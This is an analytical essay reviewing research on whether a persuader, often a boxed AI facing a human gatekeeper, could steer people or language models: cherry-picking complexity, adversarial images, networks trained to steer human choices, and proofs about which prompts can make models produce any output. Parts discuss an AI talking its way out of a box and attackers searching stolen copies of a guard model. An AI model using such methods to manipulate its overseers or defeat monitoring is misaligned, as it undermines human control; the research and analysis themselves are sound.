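Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, found that this proof was wrong. The proof required only that no object be in all of the chosen groups, but in an exact cover no object can be in more than one. For example, with the objects 1, 2 and 3 and the groups {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, no object is in all three groups, but any two of the groups overlap, so there is no exact cover. Wojtowicz had also set the threshold at complete certainty, which makes the problem easy. The persuader can mention every fact,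 because if all of them together don't make the listener certain, no selection will.

Grastien then gave a new proof that the problem is NP-hard when the threshold can be lower. Each fact stands for a group of objects, and mentioning it rules out one unfavourable possibility for each object in the group, but also some favourable ones. The persuader has to rule out every unfavourable possibility, so the chosen groups must cover every object. If groups overlap, they rule out more favourable possibilities than necessary, and Grastien set the threshold so that any overlap makes the persuader fall short. The persuader therefore succeeds only by finding an exact cover, a selection of groups that includes every object exactly once.

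None of this does much to protect a particular person. NP-hardness means that no method is fast on every case (if P and NP differ), but most cases could still be easy. Wojtowicz himself says that cherry-picking is sometimes easy. A drug company that has run 50 trials can make its drug look good by publishing the ones with the best results. Small problems are easy too. With 20 relevant facts there are about a million selections, and a computer can try them all. A persuader who is willing to lie doesn't have to search for true facts that support the desired conclusion.

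The difficulty can even work against the target. Wojtowicz uses it to explain why people accept other people's arguments when all the information is public, since an argument is much easier to follow than to come up with. Counterarguments are also hard to come up with, so a gatekeeper who wants to know whether a different selection of facts would point the opposite way must search for one, probably with far less computing power than the AI.

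His listener is also more naive than the judge, because they take facts at face value and never wonder why the speaker chose them. A persuader who faces a judge like Kamenica and Gentzkow's has to design a whole policy for what to reveal, which can also be hard. Dughmi and Xu proved in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) that when the listener has many options of different kinds, even calculating how well the best policy would do can be at least as hard as counting the solutions to a puzzle like exact cover. But with only two options, such as convicting and acquitting or opening a box and keeping it shut, the calculation can be as short as dividing p by t.

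### Should you ignore a very good persuader?

If a persuader could convince you of anything, then being convinced by it would tell you nothing. Suppose you think a claim is 50% likely to be true, and you are about to hear someone argue for it. How much you should believe it afterwards, if you find the argument convincing, depends on how often they could have convinced you of something false:

| Chance of convincing you if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | What you should believe once convinced |
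|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% likely |
| 99% | 90% | 52% likely |
| 99% | 99% | 50% likely |

A persuader with unlimited skill would therefore fail with a target who knew about the skill and followed this rule. The target may be convinced in one sense, finding every step of the argument compelling and being unable to say what is wrong with it, and still decline to act on it.

This is hard in practice. The target has to decide on the rule before the conversation starts, since a strong persuader can also argue that the rule doesn't apply this time. The target also needs to know how strong the persuader is. A person who mistakes a brilliant manipulator for an ordinary honest adviser will use the top row of the table instead of the bottom one.

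The blogger Scott Alexander defended a version of this policy in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. A friend had complained that many people lack the basic skill of accepting the conclusion of a valid argument. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later decided that accepting conclusions this way would be a terrible idea. He had read several books on unorthodox theories of ancient history and found each theory close to proven, although they contradicted one another. His feeling of being convinced was therefore worthless in that subject, so he chose to go along with the professors of archaeology.

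I think most people already do something like this with salesmen.

But a customer can lose by refusing to listen, even to a seller who cares only about making a sale. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two products and a customer who will buy one at most. The seller knows what each is worth to the customer, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and doesn't mind which one sells, so has no reason to lie about which is better. If the customer listens, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The customer gains too, ending up on average with something worth about 0.72 instead of 0.625, counting the times they keep their money.

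The customer should listen to the seller about which product to buy, but ignore any claim that they should buy anything at all. Similarly, a gatekeeper could use an AI's advice on questions where the AI has nothing to gain from a wrong answer, and ignore what it says about its own release. But it is hard to tell which questions are unrelated to its release, because a capable AI might see a connection that the gatekeeper misses.

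Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a listener can also force the speaker to reveal everything if she can commit to a rule in advance. If the judge announces that she will acquit unless she is certain of guilt, and the prosecutor believes her, his half-accurate investigation wins no convictions. His best choice is then a perfect investigation, and she convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits the 70 innocent ones.

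This rule works only if a perfect investigation is possible. If the best available evidence would leave her 95% sure, she must acquit everyone, and she is back to being right 70 times out of 100. A gatekeeper who insists on certainty that an AI is safe has the same problem, because no test can yet provide it.

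## Inputs computed to steer human perception and choice (2018 to 2024)

Economists' models of persuasion treat a message as evidence, which the listener weighs well or badly. Image-recognition programs can fail in a way that has little to do with weighing evidence. A program that correctly identifies a bear in a photograph can confidently call it a truck after someone makes changes too slight for most people to notice. Researchers use the term "adversarial example" for an input altered by calculation to cause a mistake. If people have similar weak points, a persuader might be able to steer them without giving them any reason to act.

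### How a bear becomes a truck

These programs are neural networks, which turn a picture into a probability for each label in a fixed set. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high consists of 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 255. An attacker who has the network's settings can calculate, for each number, whether raising or lowering it slightly would make "truck" more likely. The attacker changes each number in that direction, keeps every change below a fixed limit, and repeats the process.

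Each change is tiny, but they all push the same way. Suppose each number affects the score for "truck" by 0.001 per level. Changing all of them by two levels in the right directions raises the score by about 300. Changing them by two levels at random would typically move it by less than 1, because most of the changes would cancel out. A network can therefore tolerate ordinary noise and still fail on a computed alteration of the same size.

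Nobody can do this calculation on a person, because nobody can read the settings of a brain. But adversarial examples often transfer: a picture made to fool one network also fools another with a different design or different training. A picture that fools five networks at once is more likely to fool a sixth. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether pictures that fool several networks also fool people. They had some reason to expect this, since activity deep inside such networks predicts activity in the visual areas of primate brains.

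### Pictures shown for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues added a layer to the front of each of ten networks to blur pictures roughly as the eye does. They then altered photographs of cats so that the networks classified them as dogs, and vice versa, and did the same with spiders and snakes and with broccoli and cabbages. They changed pixel values by up to 32 levels out of 255. People could notice this on a screen, but given plenty of time, they would still say the picture showed the same thing.

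The 38 participants saw each picture for only 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions) before a rapid series of random patterns replaced it. They pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

People might make more mistakes with altered pictures simply because the pictures are messier, so the researchers also tested pictures with the same alteration added upside down. The upside-down alteration was just as messy but no longer matched the picture, and it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. Participants made more mistakes with the proper alteration than with the upside-down one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) puts the difference at roughly 4 to 9 percentage points for an experiment of the same design.

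In another condition, both answer choices were wrong. A participant might see an aeroplane, altered by up to 40 levels towards "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups of pictures, people chose the label the alteration favoured more than half the time. So the alterations could influence which mistake people made, at least when they saw the picture only briefly and had no correct answer to choose.

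### Which picture looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran and colleagues, most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, removed the time limit and made the alterations much smaller. They showed people two copies of the same photograph, such as one of a vase of flowers. One copy was altered so that networks labeled it a cat, and the other so that they labeled it a truck. Participants could look for as long as they liked before choosing the more cat-like copy.

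Neither copy looks anything like a cat. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. But when no colour value had changed by more than two levels, they chose the copy that the networks favoured on 52% of trials. A network that hadn't been used to make the alterations chose that copy on 85.3% of trials. Across all the sizes of alteration tested, up to 16 levels, people chose the favoured copy about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

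In some blocks of trials, the researchers instead asked which copy looked more like a truck, and people's answers to the same pairs shifted the other way. This rules out a simple preference for the cleaner picture.

An effect this small can be very well established. If people choose at random between two pictures 10,000 times, each picture will usually be chosen within about 100 of 5,000 times, so a result of 5,200 would be hard to explain by chance. But the alteration changes only about one choice in 50, and people had no reason to choose either picture over the other. When they had to name what was in a single altered picture, they made few mistakes even at 16 levels.

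Veerabadran and colleagues worry that even a weak effect could matter when a computer can apply it automatically to pictures that millions of people see. They suggest that an alteration might make a politician's photograph look slightly more cat-like. Whether one could make the politician look more trustworthy is a much more important question, and they say it is open.

### Alterations that people can see

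Researchers have got far larger effects by using networks that are harder to fool. Developers make a network more robust by training it to give the right answer on adversarial examples. Fooling it afterwards takes a different kind of alteration. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used robust networks to alter photographs and then asked people which of nine kinds of animal they saw.

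The pictures appeared for a fifth of a second. At the largest alteration, about 90% of the answers people gave no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers tried to make people see a particular new animal, people reported it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. Alterations of the same size from an ordinary network had no such effect. The share of answers that no longer matched the original animal hardly changed when people saw the pictures for anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds.

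This is much closer to control, since the researchers could start from almost any picture and choose where to move people's perception. They got 55% even with photographs taken from the internet and social media. But it is less clear that anyone was fooled. The largest alteration would change each colour value by about 20 levels if spread evenly over the picture, and it adds recognisable features of the new animal, so someone who reports a bird may be correctly describing a picture that now shows one. A painter could also turn a dog into a bird, though probably only by changing the picture much more.

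Robust networks are also unreliable predictors of what people see. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, for instance with one labeling a picture a lion and the other a race car. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, while each of the four networks predicted it about 50% of the time.

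The networks' average agreement with participants had to be 50%, because on every picture one of the pair agreed with the participant and the other disagreed. One network could still have done much better than the others, but none did. Seventeen robust networks that were not used to make the pictures offer a fairer comparison. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, whereas participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

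A persuader who tests messages on a simulation of the target could be misled in the same way. Reznik and colleagues deliberately searched for disagreements, so an ordinary search might do better, but the persuader can't tell how much better without trying messages on the target.

### Raising and lowering activity in the brain

Other researchers have tried to control brain activity directly. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan and colleagues (2019) used a neural network to model V4, a visual area partway between the eye and object recognition. They used the model to synthesise pictures to put groups of recording sites in monkeys' brains into chosen states, and could control sites separately even when the sites responded to the same part of the picture. They called the method "not yet perfect" and expected better models to give more accurate control. Gaziv, Goulding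 and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to higher levels of the visual system in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*.

In an MIT statement carried by Medical Xpress (2019), Bashivan said that with a good model of the neurons involved in feelings or mood disorders, researchers could drive those neurons in a way that relieved the disorder. A persuader could use the same ability for harmful purposes, but in 2019 researchers only hoped to build such a model.

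Language is closer to persuasion than pictures are. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) recorded the brain activity of five people as they read 1,000 six-word sentences. The researchers then trained a simple statistical model to predict the average response of the language network, a set of brain areas that respond to speech and writing. This model's input was the internal activity of GPT-2 XL, an early language model, on each sentence.

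The researchers ran the model on about 1.8 million sentences from books, websites and other collections, and picked the 250 with the highest predicted response and the 250 with the lowest. Three new people then read these sentences in the scanner. Compared with ordinary sentences, the response was 85.7% higher for the sentences predicted to be highest and 97.5% lower for those predicted to be lowest. In four more people, who read each type of sentence in blocks, it was 12.9% higher and 56.6% lower. The size of the effect evidently depends a lot on how the sentences are presented, and seven people is a very small sample.

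Tuckute and colleagues found that the language network responds most strongly to text that is surprising and not quite well formed. "Turin loves me not, nor will" produces a strong response, and "We were sitting on the couch" a weak one. They could therefore choose sentences to raise or lower activity in people they had never scanned before. But this activity roughly reflected the effort of reading, and changing it does not make people more likely to do what a sentence describes.

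The researchers also tried changing random sentences step by step, as an attacker changes pixels, instead of choosing from existing text. This raised the response by 57% in two people but failed to lower it. The results often looked like lists of words, which were absent from the model's training data, so its predictions for them were probably poor.

### Learning to steer people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, went further and tried to steer what people did. They worked in three steps:

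1. They recorded people playing a simple game and trained a small network to predict each player's next move from the moves and results so far.
2. A second network, the steering network, played the game against this imitation of a person and learned which tactics got the behaviour its designers wanted. It practised for at least 100,000 training steps, far more than any volunteer would put up with.
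3. New people played against the steering network.

The first network was their target model. It was tiny, with between 3 and 10 units according to the study's supplementary information.

| Game | People whose play trained the target model | New participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% chose as intended, on average, against 50% for an even split |
| Press a key or hold back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 when the order was random |
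| Trust game, steering network maximises its own earnings | 232 | 209 | It earned more than a partner who repaid at random |
| Trust game, steering network aims for equal earnings | 232 | 155 | The gap in earnings was smaller than with a random partner |

In the first game, a participant repeatedly chose the left or right square and saw a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before every choice, the steering network decided whether each square would pay. It had to give each square exactly 25 winning turns, so neither was better overall.

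The steering network first assigned wins to the intended square. Once a participant had settled on it, the network used up the other square's wins on turns when the participant was unlikely to choose that square and so unlikely to see them. If the participant switched to the other square, the network briefly made the intended square win more often. Some simulated players tended to return to the intended square right after trying the other one, and the network learned to place the other square's wins on those turns.

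The steering network's success depended on training it against the right target model. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a network to steer Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth. Against simulated people, that network got the intended choice only 58.1% of the time. The network trained to steer people got it 76.4% of the time in simulation and 70% of the time with real participants.

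In the second game, participants pressed the space bar whenever they saw a common symbol, and held back when they saw a rare one. The steering network set the order of the symbols with no feedback on how the participant was doing. It put more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people made more mistakes, but spread them out enough that people didn't become alert. This added about two errors in 350 turns.

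The trust game has ten rounds. In each round, the participant receives 20 units, worth a cent each, and can send any number of them to a partner. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to give back. If the participant sends all 20 and the partner returns half of the resulting 60, both come out ahead, with 30 each.

The steering network played the partner. When set to maximize its own earnings, it made large repayments in the early rounds, as high as 75% if the participant had sent very little, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It learned this strategy, which confidence tricksters have used for centuries, from a target model with three units. When set to equalize earnings, it also built trust early but kept repaying enough to share the gains.

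CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where Dezfouli worked, quoted him as calling the implications "potentially quite staggering". The experiment shows that a machine can learn from records of people's behaviour how to steer them, without being told which biases to exploit. A persuader may need far less than complete knowledge of a person to have some influence.

*Learning to Lie* (2025) extended the method. An AI assistant helped 25 teams honestly for ten rounds, then gave harmful help for fifteen. Steering based on a model learned from data lowered the teams' scores significantly, while steering based on a psychological theory had a smaller effect that could have been chance.

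In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues fitted even smaller networks to behaviour in Dezfouli's first two games. In the game with two squares, the steering changed how people responded to going unrewarded but hardly affected how they responded to a reward. People's behaviour beforehand also predicted how susceptible they would be (a correlation of −0.60). George and colleagues classed 36% of people as resistant. These people had shown almost no preference beforehand, much like someone who decides by flipping a coin and so can't be steered.

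### How far these effects are from control

The game with two squares comes closest to what the omnipotence claim describes. The squares are interchangeable, so the steering network could presumably have led people to either one. But it needed many turns of feedback and still failed on three choices in ten. A plan that required ten such choices in a row, each with an independent 70% chance of going the right way, would succeed about 3% of the time.

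Averages over many turns also don't show whether someone can be made to commit a single dangerous act, such as a gatekeeper letting an AI out of its box. A network that raises someone's error rate from 2.7% to 3.3%, as in the second game, can't control which turn the error falls on, and an error on the wrong turn wouldn't produce that act.

The participants also had almost nothing at stake. They had no reason to prefer the left square to the right, no promise to keep and no colleague to answer to. Nobody in these experiments did anything they strongly objected to.

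The steering networks in Dezfouli's first and third games also controlled the payment for each action, as Skinner controlled his hungry pigeons' food. A chatbot usually lacks this power. The participants learned sensibly from what they saw, but the network made that sample misleading. An AI that can only send text would have to create the same impression with words, and its reader may have other sources of information.

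These results don't set an upper limit on how far people can be steered, because the target models were tiny, the contact lasted minutes, and the researchers were mostly trying to learn how people see and decide. A modern system with months of someone's messages would have far more information to use. But the experiments don't show whether better models would eventually get a reluctant person to act or would only get better at swaying indifferent ones.

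### Does the mind have exploits?

A cognitive exploit would be an input that bypasses a person's judgement as a software exploit bypasses a program's checks. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk about the Google DeepMind study he had worked on, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that the study's results should make people more worried about such exploits. He said he "wouldn't stand a chance" against a system that could use his online history to generate video, sound and text for his particular brain.

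A large number of neurons doesn't guarantee that every response can be produced by some input, and neither does a large number of possible messages. People who expect exploits to exist often argue that because the brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, and evolution never had to protect it against computed inputs, some combination of signals must produce the response an attacker wants. The bear picture makes this plausible, since many tiny pushes can add up to a large one. Researchers have proved results about which responses are reachable for some language models, but nobody has for a brain.

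Sceptics reply that the experiments with pictures count against the idea. If an alteration worked by exploiting accidents in one network's wiring, it shouldn't affect a brain that is wired differently. Its effect on people suggests that networks and people are both responding to something that is really in the picture. Veerabadran and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They found that alterations from two very different types of network both influenced people, and that people preferred alterations that followed the edges of objects.

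Earlier experiments fit this too. Zhou and Firestone (2019) found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people could often guess which label a network had given to an image made to fool it. Dujmović and colleagues objected in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement is weak and depends on which answers people can choose from. For example, one network gave the label "volcano" to an image with a fluorescent orange curve. That label is easy to guess if the other options look nothing like the curve, so they offered lighter, missile and table lamp, which share the same feature. If people choose "volcano" only because an orange curve looks a bit like lava, their choice isn't evidence of a hidden flaw in human perception.

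The sceptics' argument has some merit, but the method could not have found the kind of exploit that worries the other side. Researchers computed these pictures on networks and then tested them on people, so they could find only weaknesses that people share with networks. Finding a weakness peculiar to one person's brain would require a search that used that brain or a very accurate copy of it. The absence of such weaknesses from these results is therefore weak evidence that they don't exist.

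Time also helps people. A person who isn't sure can look again, and the brain sends signals back from later stages of vision to earlier ones, whereas a network gives its answer and stops. Most of the participants who mistook a spider for a snake after seeing it for 63 milliseconds would have got it right with a longer look. The faint preference for one vase over another persisted with unlimited viewing time, but everyone could still see that both pictures showed a vase.

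Sceptics also doubt that cults and hypnosis are examples of exploits. A cult does far more than present a clever input. It answers its members' doubts, rewards obedience and fills most of their waking hours. A hypnotised person has to understand an instruction before following it, and generally has to be willing to cooperate. A strange pattern of lights also seems unlikely to spread control from one person to the next, because each victim would have to reproduce it exactly. A grievance or a fear can spread even when it is retold inaccurately, since listeners fill in the gaps from their own feelings. On this view, the inputs to worry about would strengthen ordinary motives, such as loyalty, outrage or the wish to be admired.

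One commonly cited comparison is junk food, which exploits a weakness in human appetite. It might get someone to eat 5% more, whereas an exploit in an operating system can give an attacker control of the whole computer. The reply is that religions, parties and nations have persuaded plenty of people to ruin or give up their lives without exploiting a hidden flaw in the brain. This seems right, so doubting that such exploits exist is no reason to feel safe. But these movements usually take years to persuade people, with help from friends and family, and many of the people they approach never join.

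In a 2026 opinion piece for the Belgian newspaper De Standaard, Vincent Ginis and Sam Klein called the brain a complex system "full of vulnerabilities" and described clickbait, scams and large-scale testing of advertisements as brute-force attacks on it. They also pointed out that human thought, unlike software, has no intended function. A program's owner can say when someone has made it do something it wasn't meant to do, but it is much harder to say where legitimate persuasion ends and exploitation begins. Someone who has lost money to a scam can see that it's gone, but someone whose belief has shifted will usually come up with reasons for the new belief.

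## Proofs that some input yields any output from a language model (2023 to 2025)

A language model takes in a text and calculates a probability for each possible next word, and its developers know every number in the calculation. Researchers can therefore sometimes prove whether every output has some input that produces it. The omnipotence claim is the equivalent claim about people, but it can't be tested this way because nobody can write down the function that turns what a person hears into what the person does.

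### The reachable set, written down

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, took their definitions from control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and cruise control. Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let x₀ be a text already in front of the model, u a prompt that someone puts before it, and y what the model writes next. The reachable set is

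R(x₀) = {y : some prompt u makes the model continue x₀ with y}.

R^k(x₀) is the part of R(x₀) that can be reached when u has at most k tokens. A model is fully controllable if R(x₀) contains every possible text for every x₀. This is the omnipotence claim with a model as the target, x₀ as its state, u as the message and y as the action. The definition doesn't count typing y into the text oneself. In the experiments the model always picked its most likely token, so a given prompt worked either every time or never.

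No experiment can check every possible text, so Bhargava and colleagues measured controllability on samples. They took fragments of Wikipedia articles, 8 to 32 tokens long, and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make the model produce a chosen token next. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, all far weaker than current models.

| Token they wanted next | How often they found a prompt |
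|---|---|
| The one that really came next in the article | At least 97% |
| One of the 75 that the model rated likeliest | At least 85% |
| One drawn evenly from the whole range, likeliest to least likely | 46% (Falcon-7b) |

Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer, so a low starting probability is poor evidence that an output is unreachable. But the search failed for more than half of the tokens drawn uniformly at random, even though Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about 10^48 prompts of ten tokens. All three success rates are lower bounds on the share of reachable tokens, because the search may have missed prompts that work.

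They also proved a limit for a single attention layer, the part of a model where tokens exchange information. If the existing text shifts the layer's output too far from the target, no prompt of k tokens can correct it. The largest shift a prompt can correct grows at most in proportion to k.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proved an existence result about whole behaviours, such as being offensive, rather than single tokens. It treated a model as a mixture of a well-behaved writer and an ill-behaved one, who starts with a small weight. Each sentence in the prompt shifts the weights, as evidence shifts a probability. Suppose the ill-behaved writer starts with a weight of one in a million, and each sentence of some prompt doubles the odds in its favour. After 20 sentences the two writers have about equal weight, and after 27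 the ill-behaved one has more than 99% of the weight.

If that picture is right, safety training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it always leaves some prompt that brings it back. The proof assumes that the model keeps giving each sentence full weight, however one-sided the prompt becomes. A person who heard 27 sentences all pushing the same way would probably start to discount them well before the end.

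### Does every output have an input?

In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) studied whether every possible output of a neural network has at least one input that produces it, a property called surjectivity. They analyzed components one at a time, because a chain of surjective components is also surjective.

A GPT-style model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers. Each step has the form

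g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x.

LN, short for layer normalisation, rescales x to a standard size. The function f is whatever the layer has learned, and the layer then adds the original x back. Jiang and Haghtalab proved that g can produce any vector y, as long as f is continuous:

1. LN(x) never gets larger than some fixed size, so f(LN(x)) never gets longer than some length M, however large x is.
2. Choose a target y and define F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). The length of F(x) is at most the length of y plus M.
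3. Take a ball around zero with a slightly larger radius than that. F sends every point in the ball to a point in the same ball.
4. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. So there is an x with x = y − f(LN(x)).
5. Rearranging gives f(LN(x)) + x = y, so this x produces the target.

Two identical sheets of paper can illustrate Brouwer's theorem. If one lies flat and the other is crumpled without tearing and placed on top, with no part sticking out over the edge, at least one point of the crumpled sheet is directly above the matching point of the flat one.

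In one dimension, the argument can be shown on a graph. Suppose g(x) = x + 3 sin x, where 3 sin x stands in for f(LN(x)) because it always stays between −3 and 3. The output is 10 exactly when F(x) = x, where F(x) = 10 − 3 sin x. F(x) always lies between 7 and 13, so F maps that interval into itself. F(7) is about 8.03, which is more than 7, and F(13) is about 8.74, which is less than 13, so F(x) must equal x somewhere in between. This happens at about x = 7.36, 9.13 and 11.89, and each of these inputs gives an output of about 10.

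The function 3 sin x + x can reach any number mainly because of the "+ x". 3 sin x alone never exceeds 3, but with the "+ x", anyone who wants 10 can put in a number close to 10 and adjust it slightly. This makes the theorem less alarming than it sounds. A photocopier can also produce any page if you give it that page to copy, and Jiang and Haghtalab note that the identity function, which returns whatever goes in, is surjective.

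### Which components have the property, and where the proof stops

| Component | Almost always surjective? |
|---|---|
| Two-layer network with a standard activation (ReLU or GeLU) | No |
| The same network with LN before it and x added after it | Yes |
| Attention | No |
| Attention with LN before it and x added after it | Yes |
| Retention, a simpler relative of attention | Yes |

"Almost always" allows exceptions among a network's settings, but training would practically never produce them. One example is every setting being exactly zero. For the components marked "No", some outputs are unreachable across a whole region of settings. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the small network 2·max(0, x) + max(0, −x) + 5 can never output less than 5. If you change the 2, the 1 and the 5 slightly, the network will still have a minimum output.

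Because GPT-style models consist of wrapped components, Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that safety training alone can't guarantee that no input will produce a harmful output. They see this as a reason to filter outputs as well. They tested the theorem on GPT-2, an old model, and found inputs that produced all 45 texts they tried. One of these was a sentence of 37 words that The New York Times published in 2025, years after GPT-2's training ended.

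Those inputs were vectors, but a user can only type words. Each token has one fixed vector, so only some tens of thousands of vectors are available, and hardly any of the vectors that the proof allows belong to a word. The proof also gives every output position its own input, whereas a chatbot generates tokens one at a time and uses each one as input for the next.

Jiang and Haghtalab proved that surjectivity fails after two steps if the model's output vector becomes its next input. All the layers together can move a vector only a limited distance, so the second output must lie near the first, and no input can produce two outputs that are far apart. The surjectivity theorem therefore can't be applied directly to ordinary chat. However, the result doesn't identify any words that a chatbot can't write, because a real model converts the first vector into a word before continuing.

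The theorem also guarantees that an input exists but doesn't limit how hard it is to find. Someone who wants a model to produce a particular text must already know that text, and may gain little from having the model repeat it. A robot's physical actions are different, because a saboteur can know exactly which movement he wants without being able to make it himself. Jiang and Haghtalab studied one common design of robot controller and proved that for almost any sequence of actions, some sequence of observations leads the controller to produce it. That is close to the omnipotence claim for a robot, but the proof allows the observations to be any vectors, including ones that no camera would ever record.

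### Prompts made of words

Counting prompts can prove only that some outputs are unreachable. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 ten-token prompts and 10^94 twenty-token answers. If the model always picks its most likely token, each prompt gives one answer, so ten-token prompts can reach at most about one in 10^47 of the twenty-token answers. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for prompts much shorter than the answer.

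They also proved that deciding whether a suitable prompt of reasonable length exists is NP-complete, even for one question and one desired answer. As with the persuader's choice of which facts to mention, many individual cases may still be easy. When the prompt is far longer than the answer, the model tends to give the same answer to every question of the same length that ends in the same token, so the question has almost no effect on the answer.

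Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, counted the inputs that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, can distinguish. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a transformer can't distinguish two nearly identical inputs. For prompts of a given length, this leaves a finite number of distinguishable inputs, and so a finite number of outputs. The longest texts that a prompt can generally produce grow only in proportion to the prompt's length, and beyond that the share of texts that can be produced shrinks exponentially. They also proved that a model can write only finitely many different texts, however long the prompt, under an extra assumption about how finely it can distinguish very long inputs.

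This doesn't contradict Jiang and Haghtalab, whose inputs can be as large and as precise as the proof requires. Meyer and colleagues also gave models freely chosen vectors instead of words, using up to five vectors to produce a text. Success stayed high for texts up to a certain length and fell sharply beyond it. The vectors could produce longer passages of ordinary prose than of random strings, probably because a model can fill in much of an ordinary sentence by itself.

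None of these limits would protect a gatekeeper, because a persuader who wants the box opened needs only one short output, "yes", and has a whole conversation to get it. They do rule out the most extreme idea of control, in which a brief remark could produce any long and detailed sequence of behaviour, because there are far fewer ten-word remarks than ways a person might move over the next hour.

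Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, studied conversation with feedback by asking three small models for a story with a given degree of formality, from 0 to 1. A separate program scored each story, and the next message told the model its score and whether it had been too formal or too informal. After five turns, none of the models covered the whole range from nearly every starting point. Two of them did when the opening request included five examples.

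The researchers had checked by hand that some input could produce the formality values they asked for, but a plain request with honest corrections often failed to find one. Feedback often made the models overshoot, from too informal to too formal, instead of settling on the requested value. Control improved with size across models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but even the largest missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. Larger models presumably did better because they understand requests better, which makes a cooperative target easier to direct. A target with reasons to refuse could use the same understanding to recognize what a persuader wants.

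### From a network to a person

The Brouwer argument doesn't apply to people, because it needs inputs of any size. To get an output of 1,000,000 from x + 3 sin x, x must be within 3 of 1,000,000. If x has to stay between −5 and 5, the outputs stay between about −4.74 and 4.74, so no input gives 10. The inputs to human senses are limited in the same way, since a screen can only get so bright and a reader takes in only a few hundred words a minute.

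People also have no "+ x", because nothing adds a message to the listener's movements the way a layer adds its input to its output. The nearest equivalent is repeating something aloud, which most people will do if asked, but which commits them to very little. Without that term the theorem gives no guarantee, and a person could easily be like the small network with a floor of 5. Someone who has firmly decided to say no would still say no if their brain were slightly different, so firm refusal is not a negligible exception and probably covers a large region of possible brains.

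Memory makes it harder to search for a message that works on a person, because nobody can reset the person after a failed attempt. Bhargava and colleagues, by contrast, tested every new prompt on a model in exactly the same state. Memory can also help a persuader, because it lets trust build up over months.

The proofs also leave out fatigue. A model processes the last token of a long prompt with the same settings as the first, while a person three hours into a conversation may be tired, hungry or bored. Tired people sometimes give in to end an argument, and the Chinese captors of the 1950s relied on this. But the persuader has to adapt as the person's state changes, and a night's sleep can reverse the effect.

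A person can also stop reading, whereas a function has to process any input it is given, so any message may end the conversation before it persuades the reader. The reader can also consult a colleague, who acts like a filter on a model's outputs, because a message that gets past the reader still has to get past the colleague.

### Copying as the condition for search

All these searches required running the same model again and again. According to one argument from the online debate about persuasion tools, this is the main difference between people and machines. On this view, a specially found input that makes its target agree to a request, or even switch sides, presumably wouldn't work on humans. It might work on an AI, because an attacker could steal a copy and use huge amounts of computing power to experiment on it until something worked.

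Trying a million messages on one person, at a minute each, would take nearly two years without a break, and the person would have changed by the end. A thousand copies of a model, each taking a second per message, would finish in about 17 minutes, and the original would have no record of the attempts. An AI system guarding another AI might therefore be easier to defeat than a human guard, if an attacker could get a copy of the guard model.

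If somebody could copy a person into a simulation, that person would lose this protection. The persuader could restart the conversation after every mistake, so the copy wouldn't remember failed attempts, and could keep whichever message worked best. The persuader might then find messages too rare to find by talking to the real person. But copying only helps with the search, so it wouldn't help if no message works.

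The simulation would also have to be extremely accurate. Suppose one message in a million would work, and the simulation wrongly predicts success for one message in a thousand. A persuader that tests a million messages would get about 1,000 false successes and one real one, with no way to tell them apart. The message it sends would have roughly one chance in 1,000 of working. A persuader that started from approaches known to work on similar people would do much better, because real successes would be more common among its candidates.

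The simulation would also have to include the gatekeeper's surroundings. A simulation of the gatekeeper alone can't show what happens when the real one mentions the conversation to a colleague, so the persuader would have to simulate the colleague too, or finish the attempt before the two could talk.

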